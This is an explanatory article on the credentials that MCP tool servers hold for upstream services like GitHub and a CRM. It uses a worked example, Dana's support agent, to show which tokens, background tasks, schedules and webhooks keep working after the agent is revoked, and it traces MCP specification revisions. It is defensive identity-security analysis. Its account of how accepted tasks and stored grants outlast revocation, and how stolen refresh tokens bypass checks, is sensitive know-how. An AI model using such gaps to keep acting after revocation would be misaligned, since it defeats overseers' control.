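# Credentials that tool servers and integrations hold for AI agents, and what revoking the agent leaves in place

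## What credentials does a tool server hold, and whose authority do they carry?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of steps and carries them out, usually by calling other software. A support agent might read a bug report on GitHub, change a customer's record in Salesforce and fetch a contract from Google Drive. Agents often reach such services through a tool server, a program that takes the agent's request, calls the service and passes back the result. A tool server can be a small process on the user's laptop, a connector that a software vendor runs in its cloud, or a gateway through which a company routes all its agents' traffic.

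Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic published in November 2024. It gives AI applications a common format for discovering and calling a server's tools. The MCP client is the part of the application that connects to the server and sends the calls. The services that the server connects to, such as GitHub or Salesforce, are upstream services, although some documentation calls them "downstream".

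A tool server holds a token, key or password, called an upstream credential, that it uses to prove its authority with each request to an upstream service. The agent normally has no copy. When an administrator disables the agent's account, the upstream credential stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it at the service that issued it. The harm this can do depends on the kind of credential and whose permissions it carries.

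### One request, two authorizations

Suppose a support worker named Dana has an agent that does two jobs through one MCP server, which her employer runs. The agent reads GitHub issues to see whether engineers have fixed a customer's bug, and it updates the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database of customers and their cases. Dana asks the agent to check on a bug and note the answer in the customer's file.

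1. The MCP client sends a tool call to the MCP server, along with an agent-side token, which shows that this client may use the server.
2. The MCP server checks the agent-side token.
3. The MCP server looks up the credential it holds for GitHub and sends GitHub an ordinary API request with it.
4. GitHub checks that credential and returns the issue.
5. The MCP server does the same with the CRM, using the credential it holds there.

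The request passes through two authorizations. One lets the agent use the tool server, and the other lets the tool server use the upstream service. Different systems issue the tokens, and each checks only its own. GitHub never receives the agent's token in this sequence, so it cannot detect when someone revokes that token.

On the agent's side of the chain, the Model Context Protocol's authorization page (revision of 28 July 2026) defines the MCP server as accepting tokens and the MCP client as presenting them on a user's behalf. The same server often has a second role. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may also be a client of GitHub, Slack or a database, which creates a chain of authorizations across independently operated organizations.

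*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a server as M = ⟨C, Φ⟩, leaving aside prompts and read-only resources. C is the set of things the server can do, and Φ is the authentication and authorization client it uses, such as an OAuth client. To carry out a step, the agent requests authorization through Φ with the user's credentials, and the action follows only if that succeeds. Φ is part of the server in this notation, so removing the agent leaves Φ in place.

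### How OAuth gives out access

OAuth is a family of standards for giving one application limited access to an account on another service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) begins with the older practice, in which users gave third-party applications their passwords. The application had to store the password and could do nearly everything the user could. To revoke one application's access, the user had to change the password, which revoked access for all the others too. OAuth gives each application its own credentials, so the user can revoke them one application at a time.

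Hardt defines four roles:

- The resource owner is able to give access to the data. In the example this is Dana, for whatever her GitHub and CRM accounts can reach.
- The client is the application that wants access.
- The authorization server checks who the resource owner is, obtains her consent and issues tokens.
- The resource server holds the data and accepts the tokens. A single company may run both servers.

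A program's OAuth role depends on the connection. The MCP server is a resource server when Dana's agent connects to it and a client when it connects to GitHub. None of the four OAuth roles covers an agent behind the client. Basic OAuth identifies the MCP server to GitHub as an application acting for Dana, but it doesn't identify the agent that made the request.

To connect GitHub, the MCP server sends Dana's browser to GitHub's authorization server. GitHub signs her in and prompts her to approve the access that the MCP server requested. If she approves, GitHub sends the browser back with an authorization code. The MCP server sends GitHub that code, authenticates as a registered application, and receives an access token. Dana's GitHub password never passes through the MCP server.

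Hardt calls the credential that represents the owner's approval an "authorization grant", and the code is one type of it. In everyday administration, a grant is something longer-lived, the recorded consent from which the client's tokens come. In this second sense, Dana's grant to the MCP server outlasts the code, which the server uses up within moments. Hardt also defines a client credentials grant, which involves no user. The application authenticates as itself and receives a token for resources it controls, or for access that somebody arranged with the authorization server beforehand.

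An access token is the string that the client presents with each request. It grants access for a limited time and within a particular scope, which is the list of permitted actions, such as reading issues but not changing code. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that the client uses to get new access tokens when old ones expire. The client sends it only to the authorization server, which may choose not to issue one. An MCP server that stores a refresh token can renew its access without asking Dana again, so its access can continue even if each access token lasts only an hour.

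Tokens also have an audience, which is the only service that should accept them. Hardt's specification allows one authorization server to issue tokens for several resource servers. Without an audience, a token that Dana approved for one of them might work at another. The agent-side token's audience is the MCP server, and the GitHub token's audience is GitHub.

Some credentials don't come from OAuth. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, distinguishes two common kinds of static credential. An API key is a single string that opens an API directly and often isn't tied to a particular person. A personal access token belongs to a user and carries that user's access. Someone generates either kind on the service's website and copies it to wherever the software needs it. No consent page names the application, and the credential often has no expiry date. If Dana pastes the same personal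 access token into three programs, she has the same problem as with a shared password, because revoking it for one program revokes it for all three.

### The credentials in Dana's chain

In the basic version of the example, Dana has gone through the OAuth consent page twice, once for GitHub and once for the CRM. The chain then contains these credentials:

| Credential | Issuer | Holder | Who can revoke it |
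|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own sign-in credential | The employer's identity system | The platform that runs the agent | The employer's identity administrators |
| Agent-side access token, and any refresh token | The authorization server for the MCP server | The MCP client | Administrators of that authorization server |
| Client ID and secret for GitHub, which identify the MCP server as an application | GitHub, at registration | The MCP server | Whoever registered the application, or GitHub |
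| GitHub access token for Dana, and any refresh token | GitHub | The MCP server | Dana, or GitHub; an organization's administrators where GitHub gives them that control |
| Client ID and secret for the CRM | The CRM vendor, at registration | The MCP server | Whoever registered the application, or the CRM vendor |
| CRM access token for Dana, and any refresh token | The CRM's authorization server | The MCP server | Dana or a CRM administrator, depending on the product |

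The employer's identity administrators can disable the agent's sign-in and, if they also run the authorization server, cancel the agent-side tokens. GitHub or the CRM vendor issued every other credential in the table, and only the issuer can invalidate it. Whoever runs the MCP server can delete its copy of Dana's GitHub token, but this doesn't revoke the token, so any other copy would still work.

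The client secrets are easy to overlook because they give no access to Dana's data by themselves. The MCP server uses them to prove its identity when it exchanges an authorization code or a refresh token. Cancelling the GitHub secret would therefore stop the server from renewing GitHub access for Dana and every colleague who uses it.

A tool server's credential may permit more than the agent's list of tools suggests. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) compared MCP servers with the web APIs behind them. GitHub's API has over 600 operations, while its official MCP server had 51 tools. Across 42 servers whose vendors publish a machine-readable description of their API, the median server covered 19% of the available operations, and 93% of all delete operations had no tool. A short tool list restricts the agent as long as it goes through the server, but only the upstream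 service limits what the credential can do. If the key in the server's configuration allows deletion, anyone who takes the key can delete things, even if the server has no tool for it.

Mastouri and colleagues found that 80 of 87 official servers that rely wholly on a vendor's web API only translate the tool call, send it to the API and return the answer. Only 23 of the 87 let the person who installs them switch off some of the tools. In practice, the upstream service largely decides what a request may do, based on the credential.

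### Five ways to set up the upstream side

Dana's employer could have built the same agent differently. The table compares five common arrangements, which differ in whose permissions apply at GitHub or the CRM and in how many people lose access when somebody revokes the credential.

| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply upstream | How long the credential lasts | Who loses access on revocation |
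|---|---|---|---|
| Local server with an API key at start-up | Those of the key, often the user's own | Until somebody revokes it, or until its expiry date if it has one | The user, and every other program with the same key |
| Remote server with an OAuth grant for each user | The user's, within the approved scope | Access token: usually short. Refresh token: as long as the upstream service allows | That user, for every agent that reaches the service through this grant |
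| Remote server with one shared service account | The service account's, the same for everyone | A key or password: until somebody changes it. Short tokens: renewable while the account's secret is valid | Every user and agent on the server |
| SaaS connector that a vendor runs | Those of the user who connected it, or of an administrator who connected it for the whole organization | As for any OAuth grant or key; the vendor stores it | One user or the whole organization, depending on who gave consent |
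| Gateway or token vault | Those of whichever credential the vault supplies | As for the stored credential; some vaults replace it on a schedule | Everyone whose requests use that credential |

**Local server.** The AI application starts the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server as a process on the user's machine and talks to it over standard input and output (stdio). An undated draft of the MCP specification tells such servers to take their credentials from the environment, the settings a process receives at start-up. Mastouri and colleagues show how this works with Trello, a project management service. Their software generates an MCP server from Trello's API description, along with a file that has blanks for the key. The user fills in the key, and the Claude desktop application starts the server. When the user asks for a new card, the model picks a tool and fills in the title. The server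 adds the key from the file and sends the request to Trello, so the model doesn't need to see the key.

The weak point is storage. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes long-lived keys stored in plain text on users' disks. On macOS, any user or process on the machine could read Claude Desktop's configuration file. Some people typed their keys into the chat, and Cursor and Windsurf then saved the conversation in log files that any user or process could also read. A community-made server for the design tool Figma accepted the key through a tool call and wrote it to another such file. These observations date from April 2025, and particular products may have changed since, but they show how one key turns into several copies, including copies in cloud backups, that remain after the user uninstalls the agent.

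Trail of Bits recommends storing credentials in the operating system's encrypted credential store when the service does not support OAuth. Containers are another partial solution. Pan and colleagues packaged each of their servers as a container and supplied the credentials when it started, so the container image did not include a working key.

**A server can hold a separate grant for each user**, as in Dana's basic case. This is common among remote servers with OAuth. Of the 119 that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 pass authorization on to another service in this way. The MCP server must keep a separate token for each person and use the correct one for each call. If Dana cannot see a private repository on GitHub, neither can her agent. Withdrawing her grant does not affect her colleagues' access.

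If Dana has two agents that both use this MCP server, they will normally share her one GitHub grant, and GitHub cannot revoke it for only one of them. GitHub's logs also may not show whether Dana or an agent made a change. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, lists four recurring failures, one of which is that services cannot tell an agent's actions from those of its human.

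With **a shared service account**, the employer creates one account in the CRM for the MCP server, and all calls go through it. The server may hold a static key, or it may use OAuth's client credentials grant to get short-lived tokens in its own name. Set-up is quick, and nobody has to approve a consent page. However, the CRM applies the account's permissions, not Dana's. If the account can read every customer's file, Dana's agent can too, unless the MCP server adds its own checks. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* warns that when an operator sets credentials on the server without role-based access control, users can end up with more access than they should have.

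Sharing an account also makes administrators reluctant to revoke its key, because changing the key to stop one misbehaving agent stops everyone else's work too. Sharing seems to be widespread. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right. These figures are second-hand and cover agents in general, not just those that use tool servers, so they are at best a rough indication.

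**A vendor's connector.** Many people never install a tool server. They press "connect" in an AI product or an integration service and approve a consent page at the CRM, and the vendor does the rest. This can be the same OAuth grant as before, but the tokens are now in a store that Dana's employer does not run and usually cannot inspect. The consent page also names the vendor's application, so a CRM administrator who later reviews the connected applications will see that name and perhaps no mention of an agent. If an administrator connected the product for the whole company, Dana's agent may be working with an administrator's permissions, and revoking the grant disconnects everyone at the company.

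A gateway puts many tool servers behind one address. A token vault stores upstream credentials in one place and supplies them when a server needs them. Products combine these functions differently, so calling a product a gateway does not establish where the upstream credentials are kept. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) summarizes the documentation of three gateways. According to that summary, Docker's handles secrets and OAuth. Microsoft's provides authentication, rate limits and logging in front of unmodified servers. Cloudflare's places several servers behind one endpoint and controls which users can reach which tools. Controls like those described for Microsoft and Cloudflare can govern the agent's access to tool servers while each server keeps its own keys.

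Hosting platforms can do something similar. Smithery, which hosts MCP servers for other developers, puts one central authorization server in front of all of them, according to *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026). External probes found that no Smithery servers accepted unauthenticated callers, while 35% of those hosted elsewhere did. The paper attributes this to the platform's defaults rather than to the care of individual developers. The finding covers only who may call the servers, not the keys the servers hold for upstream services.

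Keeping a key in a vault improves how it is stored, but GitHub or the CRM still receives the same key and applies the same permissions. Astrix, the security company where Skverer works, released a tool that fetches a secret from Amazon's secrets store and starts the MCP server with that secret in its environment, so no key has to sit in a configuration file. Skverer concedes that this does nothing about secrets that are too broad or too long-lived, although an organization can set the vault to replace them automatically.

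### What surveys of public servers found

Static keys were far more common than OAuth in 2025, at least in public code. The most careful evidence comes from Mastouri and colleagues. They took the official catalogue of MCP servers as it stood on 31 July 2025, with 345 entries. They then dropped entries without real source code, vendors without a public web API, and projects with fewer than 10 stars on GitHub. That left 116 servers, and 87 of these used the vendor's web API for all their tools. The researchers read the configuration files and start-up code of those 87 by hand and recorded how each obtained its upstream credential:

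| Upstream credential | Servers | Share of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| API key | 42 | 48.3% |
| Bearer token sent with each request | 15 | 17.2% |
| Several credentials together, such as a key and a secret | 11 | 12.6% |
| OAuth 2.0 | 9 | 10.3% |
| Cloud identity or command-line sign-in | 9 | 10.3% |
| Username and password | 1 | 1.1% |

Three researchers first coded 25 of the servers separately and agreed almost completely on this question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). The categories still aren't fully distinct. "Bearer token" describes how a server sends a token but not where the token came from, so some of those 15 may be closer to OAuth than the label implies. The sample also excludes small projects.

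Of the 87 servers, 44 ran only over stdio, on the user's own machine, which partly explains the low share of OAuth. A local program with one user has less need of a consent page than a remote service with thousands. The protocol's early history also contributed. Skverer recalls that the first specification did not mention where servers should keep credentials, and that the early sample servers for GitHub and GitLab used personal access tokens. Thousands of developers then copied the samples. Trail of Bits also notes that many MCP tools ask for API keys because not every service supports OAuth.

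Skverer's own count, which Astrix reported in October 2025, is larger and rougher. It covered 5,205 GitHub repositories and found that 53% of servers relied on static keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% on OAuth. A language model sorted the repositories by reading each project's introductory text, not its code. About 30% of them were not real MCP servers, but *Agent Authenticator* omits this and describes the result as an analysis of 5,205 servers. For another 26.4% of servers, the model found a mention of credentials but could not identify the kind. Astrix also sells products for managing such credentials. Even so, if the unknown cases are set aside, OAuth accounts for roughly one server in seven, not far from the one in ten that Mastouri and colleagues found by hand.

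Both counts predate the protocol's revisions of November 2025 and July 2026, and the share of OAuth may well have risen since.

Other surveys report quite different figures because they measured what a client must present to connect to a server. Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of 7,973 live remote servers required clients to present a static key or token and 30.45% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers on the public internet lacked OAuth. A server that requires OAuth from its clients may still use a five-year-old API key to access a CRM, and neither survey would have counted that key.

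Some upstream credentials are public. *Agent Authenticator* cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. On mcp.so, a public directory of MCP servers, developers can post sample configurations for their servers, and some had included their own GitHub tokens. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that five of these tokens still worked in July 2025. Such a token can carry its owner's right to change the server's source code, which an attacker could use to add malicious tool descriptions to a server that other people already trust.

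## What keeps working after an agent's identity is revoked?

Suppose Dana's employer decides to stop her support agent, and at 09:00 an administrator disables the agent's account at the company's identity provider, the system that manages accounts and sign-ins. The agent's MCP client still has an agent-side token that expires at 09:40. The MCP server still has an access token for Dana's GitHub account that expires at 09:55, and a refresh token with no fixed expiry. These lifetimes are illustrative, and real ones vary by service.

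At 08:58, two minutes before the administrator acted, the agent had asked the server to check 400 bug reports and update the CRM record of every affected customer. The server accepted the job and started running it in the background.

| Time | New calls from the agent | The server's access to GitHub | The background job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, account disabled | Succeed or fail, depending on how the server checks tokens | Works | Continues |
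| 09:40, agent-side token expires | Fail | Works | Continues |
| 09:55, GitHub access token expires | Fail | The server uses its refresh token to get a new access token | Continues |
| The following weeks | Fail | Renewable until someone revokes the grant or GitHub ends it | Finished, but scheduled jobs may still run |

Disabling the agent's account at 09:00 prevents it from signing in again but doesn't change the token the client already has. If the server accepts that token until it expires, the agent can keep reading GitHub issues and changing customer records for another 40 minutes.

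At 09:40 the client needs a new agent-side token, and it may have its own refresh token to get one. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that publishes guidance on MCP, notes that the protocol's 28 July 2026 revision documents how clients can request a refresh token. The table assumes that the authorization server checks the agent's account before renewing anything, finds it disabled and refuses. A server that skips this check, or that has no connection to the employer's identity provider, could keep issuing tokens to the disabled agent.

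The server's GitHub token expires at 09:55, in the middle of the background job. The server sends GitHub the refresh token and authenticates with its client secret. GitHub issues a new access token because Dana's grant is still in place and GitHub has received no notice about the agent. If no job were running, the server might not renew the token until somebody next needed GitHub, possibly weeks later, but the access would remain available in the meantime.

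### Three separate questions

People often ask whether a revoked agent "still has access" to GitHub. That question combines three others, and each has its own answer:

- **Can the agent still call the tool server?** This depends on the agent-side token and on how the server checks it.
- **Can the tool server still call the upstream service?** This depends on the upstream credential, which only GitHub can invalidate.
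- **Can anyone else use the stored credential?** This depends on who else can send requests to the server, and on who can copy the credential out of it.

At 09:45 the server can still call GitHub, and other people may be able to use the surviving GitHub token. The revoked agent can't use it at this point, because the agent has no copy and the server refuses its calls. In the Model Context Protocol's official software kit for Python, if a request has no token, or has one that the server's verifier rejects, the server returns the error "401 Unauthorized" and doesn't process the request, regardless of how many upstream credentials it holds.

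A local server is an exception because it usually has no agent-side token to check, and its GitHub key may be in a file that the agent can read. Disabling the agent's account stops calls through the server only if the application that runs the agent also shuts it down. An agent that has already read the key could use the key without the server.

No common mechanism links an agent's token to the credentials a tool server uses for upstream services, so revoking the token has no effect on those credentials unless a developer has built a link. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) observed that MCP had not fully standardized how a server authenticates to services such as Salesforce or GitHub on the agent's behalf, and developers often wrote their own solutions.

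### How the server checks the agent's token

The 40 minutes after 09:00 depend on how the MCP server validates tokens. There are two common methods.

Under local validation, the token is a signed document, usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), that lists its issuer, the server that should accept it (the audience) and its expiry time. The authorization server signs it with a private key, and the MCP server keeps a copy of the matching public key. For each call, the MCP server checks the signature, audience and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so the check is fast and works even when the authorization server is down. However, revocation only changes a record at the authorization server. At 09:01, the token held by Dana's agent still has a valid signature and doesn't expire until 09:40, so the MCP server still accepts it.

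Under introspection, the MCP server sends the token to the authorization server to check whether it is active. The token can then be opaque, meaning a random string with no readable content. If the authorization server cancelled the token at 09:00, a call at 09:01 fails. However, each call requires an extra request, and the MCP server can't work when the authorization server is unavailable. Some servers make fewer requests by saving each result for a few minutes. With a five-minute cache, the agent could keep working until 09:05.

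According to NHIMG, a site that offers courses on non-human identities, introspection makes central revocation easier to enforce, while a self-contained JWT may stay valid until it expires unless the server checks a revocation list or receives notice that the signing key has changed. But changing the key invalidates every token signed with the old one, including those of agents that nobody meant to stop.

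Introspection also helps only if the authorization server has cancelled the token, and disabling an account does not always cancel it. The authorization page in the Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 allows the authorization server to be separate from the MCP server and leaves its implementation out of scope. If a vendor runs both servers and the employer runs only the identity provider, the vendor's authorization server may still report the token as active after 09:00.

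### Work that the server has already accepted

The agent's background job doesn't depend on either method, because the agent has already made its call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a standard way to run such jobs, called tasks. Tasks were an experimental part of the core protocol in the 25 November 2025 revision. According to MCP's changelog, the 28 July 2026 revision moved them into an official extension, so clients and servers can choose whether to support them.

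In Dana's example, a task works as follows:

1. The agent's client sends an ordinary tool call and declares that it supports tasks.
2. The server decides that the job will take a while. It saves a record of the task and returns a task ID in place of a result.
3. The client asks for the status at intervals, using the ID. If the server needs an answer from the user, the status changes to "input required" and the client sends the answer.
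4. When the job ends, the client uses the ID to collect the result.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an undated draft of the extension's specification, requires the server to store a task durably before returning its ID. The requirement is there for reliability, so that the client can disconnect or restart and then resume with the same ID, as the *Tasks* overview page explains. But the job can also continue after the client is revoked, because between 09:00 and the end of the job the server needs only its own credentials for GitHub and the CRM.

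The official software kits can behave this way too. In the Model Context Protocol's C# kit, each background call gets its own resources, which remain available until the tool finishes. South notes that long-running tasks may outlast their original access tokens and therefore need a secure way to refresh them. Refreshing tokens lets a legitimate job finish but also lets Dana's job continue past 09:55.

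If the job ends at 10:30, the server will have updated the customer records in the CRM, but the agent won't be able to collect the result because its identity has been revoked. The changes remain unless somebody reverses them.

#### Why it is hard to stop a task from outside

The extension includes a cancel request, but the specification calls cancellation "cooperative". The server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work, so a task can end as "completed" after its client has cancelled it. *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that created the extension, explains that in many systems a separate worker process controls whether and when a cancellation takes effect, so the server often can't report the outcome immediately.

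A server that refuses all calls from a disabled agent will also refuse its cancel requests. An administrator who wants to stop the job through the protocol has to send the cancel request before disabling the agent, or send it from another client that the server accepts.

The administrator also needs to know which tasks exist. The 2025 version of the feature had a request that listed them, but the 2026 extension removed it because, according to Chang and McCaffrey, a server can't always tell which tasks belong to which caller. The same revision removed sessions, the protocol's way of grouping one client's requests. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that this left no natural scope for such a list. Removing the list request keeps callers from seeing one another's tasks, but an administrator who doesn't have the task IDs must rely on the server's own records or management tools.

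Each task has a time to live, which is 3,600,000 milliseconds, or one hour, in the specification's longer example. Once that time has passed, the server may mark the task as failed and delete the record, but it isn't required to do either or to stop the job. The server can also change the time to live while the task is running, or set it to unlimited.

Tasks that wait for an answer are easier to contain. Suppose the server has to ask Dana for confirmation before it changes each customer's record. After 09:40 the agent's client can no longer pass on her answer, so the job waits. But the server still holds the unfinished task, and another client might be able to supply the answer.

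#### Who can collect the result

Another client could pick up the task if the server treats the task ID as sufficient permission. The specification allows servers to use task IDs as bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, but requires IDs that outsiders can't guess. *MCP 2026-07-28*, a guide to the release candidate (Jaiswal, 2026), describes the ability of a different client instance to continue the work with the same ID as an advantage.

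*Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the AI security company Mindgard, argues that the published extension lacks an important rule. Chang and McCaffrey's proposal requires servers to check, on every request about a task, that the client has permission to access it. Mindgard found the proposal's other three security points word for word in the published specification, but the project's history showed that the specification had never contained this one. Mindgard thinks someone left it out by accident while combining the texts.

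The core protocol still requires servers to validate access tokens, so a revoked agent with no valid token can't use a task ID at a server that follows that rule. But a second client with its own valid token could obtain the ID from a log file, a support ticket or a model's conversation. A server that checks only the token and the ID could then give that client the task's result or accept its answers.

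Mindgard considers whether the core rule already prevents this. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the July revision, covers tokens and their audiences. As Mindgard quotes it, the page also includes an instruction for servers to take all necessary steps to keep data from unauthorized parties. Mindgard reads the passage as a rule about token audiences, which doesn't limit a caller to its own tasks. The wording could support a stricter reading, but it doesn't define who is authorized to see a particular task, so developers could reasonably disagree.

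Mindgard also found nothing in the extension that ties a task's lifetime to that of the token that authorized it. The extension doesn't require a task to end when someone revokes the token, or specify whether the same user can collect the result with a newer one. Mindgard recommends that developers decide in advance what happens to running tasks when a token is revoked. It analyzed the text of a draft and didn't demonstrate a flaw in any particular product. The Model Context Protocol's working group on tasks is still collecting feedback and resolving ambiguities before it moves the extension into the core protocol.

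### Schedules and event subscriptions

Unlike a task, which eventually finishes, a schedule can start new work indefinitely. Dana's agent might have set up a nightly job that copies the status of GitHub issues into the CRM. If the schedule runs on the agent's platform and calls the MCP server with an agent-side token, the job fails once that token has expired. If the MCP server or a SaaS connector runs the schedule, the job doesn't need an agent-side token. At 02:00 the server uses its refresh token to get a new GitHub access token and copies the statuses as usual. An administrator therefore has to find out which system starts the job.

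With an event subscription, a program receives updates without requesting each one. For example, it can register a web address with GitHub, which then sends a message there whenever an issue changes. Developers call this a webhook. The Model Context Protocol's official extensions include one for subscribing to events in upstream systems.

The hosting platform Smithery documents its own version, in which Smithery asks the MCP server to subscribe when a consumer activates a trigger. The server registers a webhook with the upstream service, then sends each event straight to the consumer's address, signed with a secret it received for that purpose. Smithery renews the subscription at intervals and asks the server to remove the webhook when the consumer deletes the trigger or stops refreshing it.

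In a design like this, disabling the agent's account ends the subscription only if it causes one of those two events. If another part of the agent's platform keeps refreshing the trigger, the server can keep sending data from GitHub to the agent's address, even though the agent can't call the server. The agent can act on that data only if its program is still running.

### Other clients and stolen copies

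If Dana has a second agent on the same MCP server, that agent has its own agent-side token and can still use her GitHub grant after the first agent is revoked. Dana would want this if the second agent is trustworthy. But if her employer disabled the first agent because somebody had tampered with her instructions or files, the second may have read the same material and can make the same changes through the same grant.

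The first agent may also have more than one credential, as NHIMG warns a single "user" can. Many remote servers accept a static key from their clients, and that key is often not connected to the employer's identity provider. If Dana once pasted a key for the MCP server into the agent's settings, disabling the account leaves that key valid. Her agent, or any other program with a copy of the key, could still call the server at 09:45 and reach GitHub through the stored grant.

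Someone who steals the upstream credential can send requests directly to the upstream service, bypassing the tool server and the agent-side checks. Attackers used refresh tokens this way against customers of the sales platform Drift, as The Hacker News describes. A stolen GitHub access token works until 09:55 with no further proof of identity. Using the refresh token normally requires the server's client secret too, but a server that stores one often stores the other.

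Disabling the agent has no effect on such a thief. It may make the theft harder to notice if the employer stops monitoring an integration it believes is no longer in use.

### What four common actions cancel

Administrators and users can "remove" an agent in several ways. The table shows what each one does in Dana's basic arrangement, where the server holds a separate GitHub grant for her.

| Action | New calls from the agent | The server's GitHub grant | Accepted tasks and the server's own schedules |
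|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent at the identity provider | Stop when the current token expires, or sooner if the server learns of the change through introspection | Remains | Continue |
| Revoke the agent-side token | Stop at once with introspection; otherwise at expiry. The agent may be able to get a new token | Remains | Continue |
| Remove the server from the client's settings | Stop from that client | Remains | Continue |
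| Disable Dana's user account | Depends on whether the agent's access relies on her account | Depends on the upstream service | Continue if the server's credentials still work |

The administrator needs to both disable the agent's account and revoke its access token, though neither action changes anything at GitHub. If only the token is revoked, the agent can get another by using a refresh token or signing in again, and if only the account is disabled, the current token may keep working until 09:40.

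Removing the server from the client's settings is the weakest of the four, although it may look the most final to Dana. The client deletes the server's address and perhaps its copy of the agent-side token. Unless the client also sends the authorization server a revocation request, any other copy of the token still works. The MCP server still has the GitHub grant, so if Dana adds the server again, she may find GitHub already connected and see no consent page. Removing a local server normally stops its process, but the API key is still valid at the service that issued it.

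The effect of disabling Dana's own account varies most. Roam's developer documentation page *Token revoked* lists the deactivation of a user through SCIM among the events that revoke an application's token. SCIM is a standard that identity providers use to create and deactivate accounts at other services. The revocation doesn't mean that the application has been uninstalled. The article in The Hacker News, a vendor's contribution that promotes Material Security's monitoring product, says that OAuth grants don't expire when employees leave or reset when passwords change, which is too broad as a general rule.

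The outcome depends on whether the upstream service is told that Dana has left and how it responds. *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, proposes a common message for this purpose. The sender authenticates itself, identifies a user, for example by email address, and asks the receiving service to revoke all of that user's tokens. This would end the MCP server's access to Dana's account at that service, along with her other applications' access. It is much too broad for an employer that wants to stop one agent while Dana keeps working.

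Disabling Dana's account also doesn't affect credentials that aren't hers, such as a shared service account's key or a grant that an administrator approved for the whole company. If the support agent has its own identity at the employer, it may keep running after Dana leaves, with access that no current employee remembers approving.

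## What does the MCP specification require of a server that calls other services?

None of the four versions of the MCP specification's authorization pages since March 2025 requires a server to revoke its upstream credentials when an agent's authorization ends. After an administrator disables Dana's agent, the MCP server can therefore keep its access to her GitHub account for weeks without breaking any rule in those pages.

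Most of the rules cover the agent's connection to the server. Fewer cover the server's own connections to services such as GitHub.

| Revision | The agent's connection to the server | The server's connection to upstream services |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The server may issue its own tokens | The server must map upstream tokens to its own and check the upstream token first |
| 18 June 2025 | The server becomes a resource server and must check each token's audience | The server must use a separate upstream token; the March mapping rules disappear |
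| 25 November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with a public metadata document | A standard procedure lets the server obtain upstream credentials from the user |
| 28 July 2026 | No protocol sessions; new checks on who issued a code or credential | The procedure changes form, but the server still stores the credentials |

The specification uses capitalized words to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers need a good reason to ignore, and MAY marks an option.

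### Which servers the rules cover

Authorization is optional in all four versions of the Model Context Protocol specification. The 25 November 2025 version recommends that HTTP servers that support authorization follow its authorization rules, and that local stdio servers instead take their credentials from the environment.

This leaves out about half of the 87 official servers that Mastouri and colleagues examined. The authorization pages don't limit the scope or lifetime of the API keys that such servers hold, and they don't describe how to revoke those keys.

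The specification also can't bind GitHub or Salesforce. In the July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol's security page recommends short-lived access tokens. For public clients, which can't store a secret securely, it requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens as clients use them. Both provisions apply to whoever issues the agent-side token. GitHub decides how long the server's GitHub tokens last.

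### The one-way link of March 2025

The Model Context Protocol's text of 26 March 2025 allowed an MCP server to act as its own authorization server while relying on a third party such as GitHub. Dana would have connected her agent like this:

1. The MCP client starts an OAuth authorization with the MCP server.
2. The server sends Dana's browser to GitHub.
3. Dana approves access for the server.
4. GitHub sends the browser back to the server with an authorization code.
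5. The server exchanges the code for a GitHub access token.
6. The server generates a token of its own and ties it to the GitHub session.
7. The client receives the server's token and uses it for tool calls.

A server that worked this way had to keep a secure mapping between GitHub's tokens and its own, and to check the status of the GitHub token before accepting the matching agent-side token. If Dana withdrew the server's access at GitHub, the server was supposed to detect this on the agent's next call and refuse the call, even if the agent-side token was hours from expiring.

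The text imposed no such duty in the opposite case. If Dana's employer cancelled the agent-side token, the server had to reject it but could keep and renew the GitHub token.

The revision came close to requiring revocation when it said servers had to "implement appropriate token lifecycle management". A careful developer might take this to include revoking the GitHub token, but the text didn't define the phrase. The next item on the same list required servers to handle the expiration and renewal of third-party tokens, which keeps access going. For servers that didn't publish their own addresses, the revision also set defaults for authorizing a user, issuing a token and registering a client, but not for revoking a token.

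The March rule is hard to apply to a server with several upstream services. Dana's server has one token for GitHub and another for the CRM. If her GitHub token stops working and the server rejects the agent-side token, the agent loses access to the CRM as well. The rule's text covered only a single third-party session.

### Separate tokens from June 2025

The 18 June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification redefined the MCP server as a resource server, which accepts tokens but doesn't have to issue them. Under the March version, a client looked for the authorization addresses at the root of the MCP server's own domain. Now each server must publish protected resource metadata (RFC 9728), a document that lists the authorization servers it relies on. The authorization server can belong to a different organization, such as Dana's employer.

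With that separation, a token for one MCP server might end up at another. The June text therefore requires clients to use resource indicators (RFC 8707), naming the intended MCP server in both the authorization request and the token request. The MCP server must then check that the token was meant for it. Clients have to send the indicator even if the authorization server doesn't support it, in which case the MCP server needs another way to confirm the token's audience.

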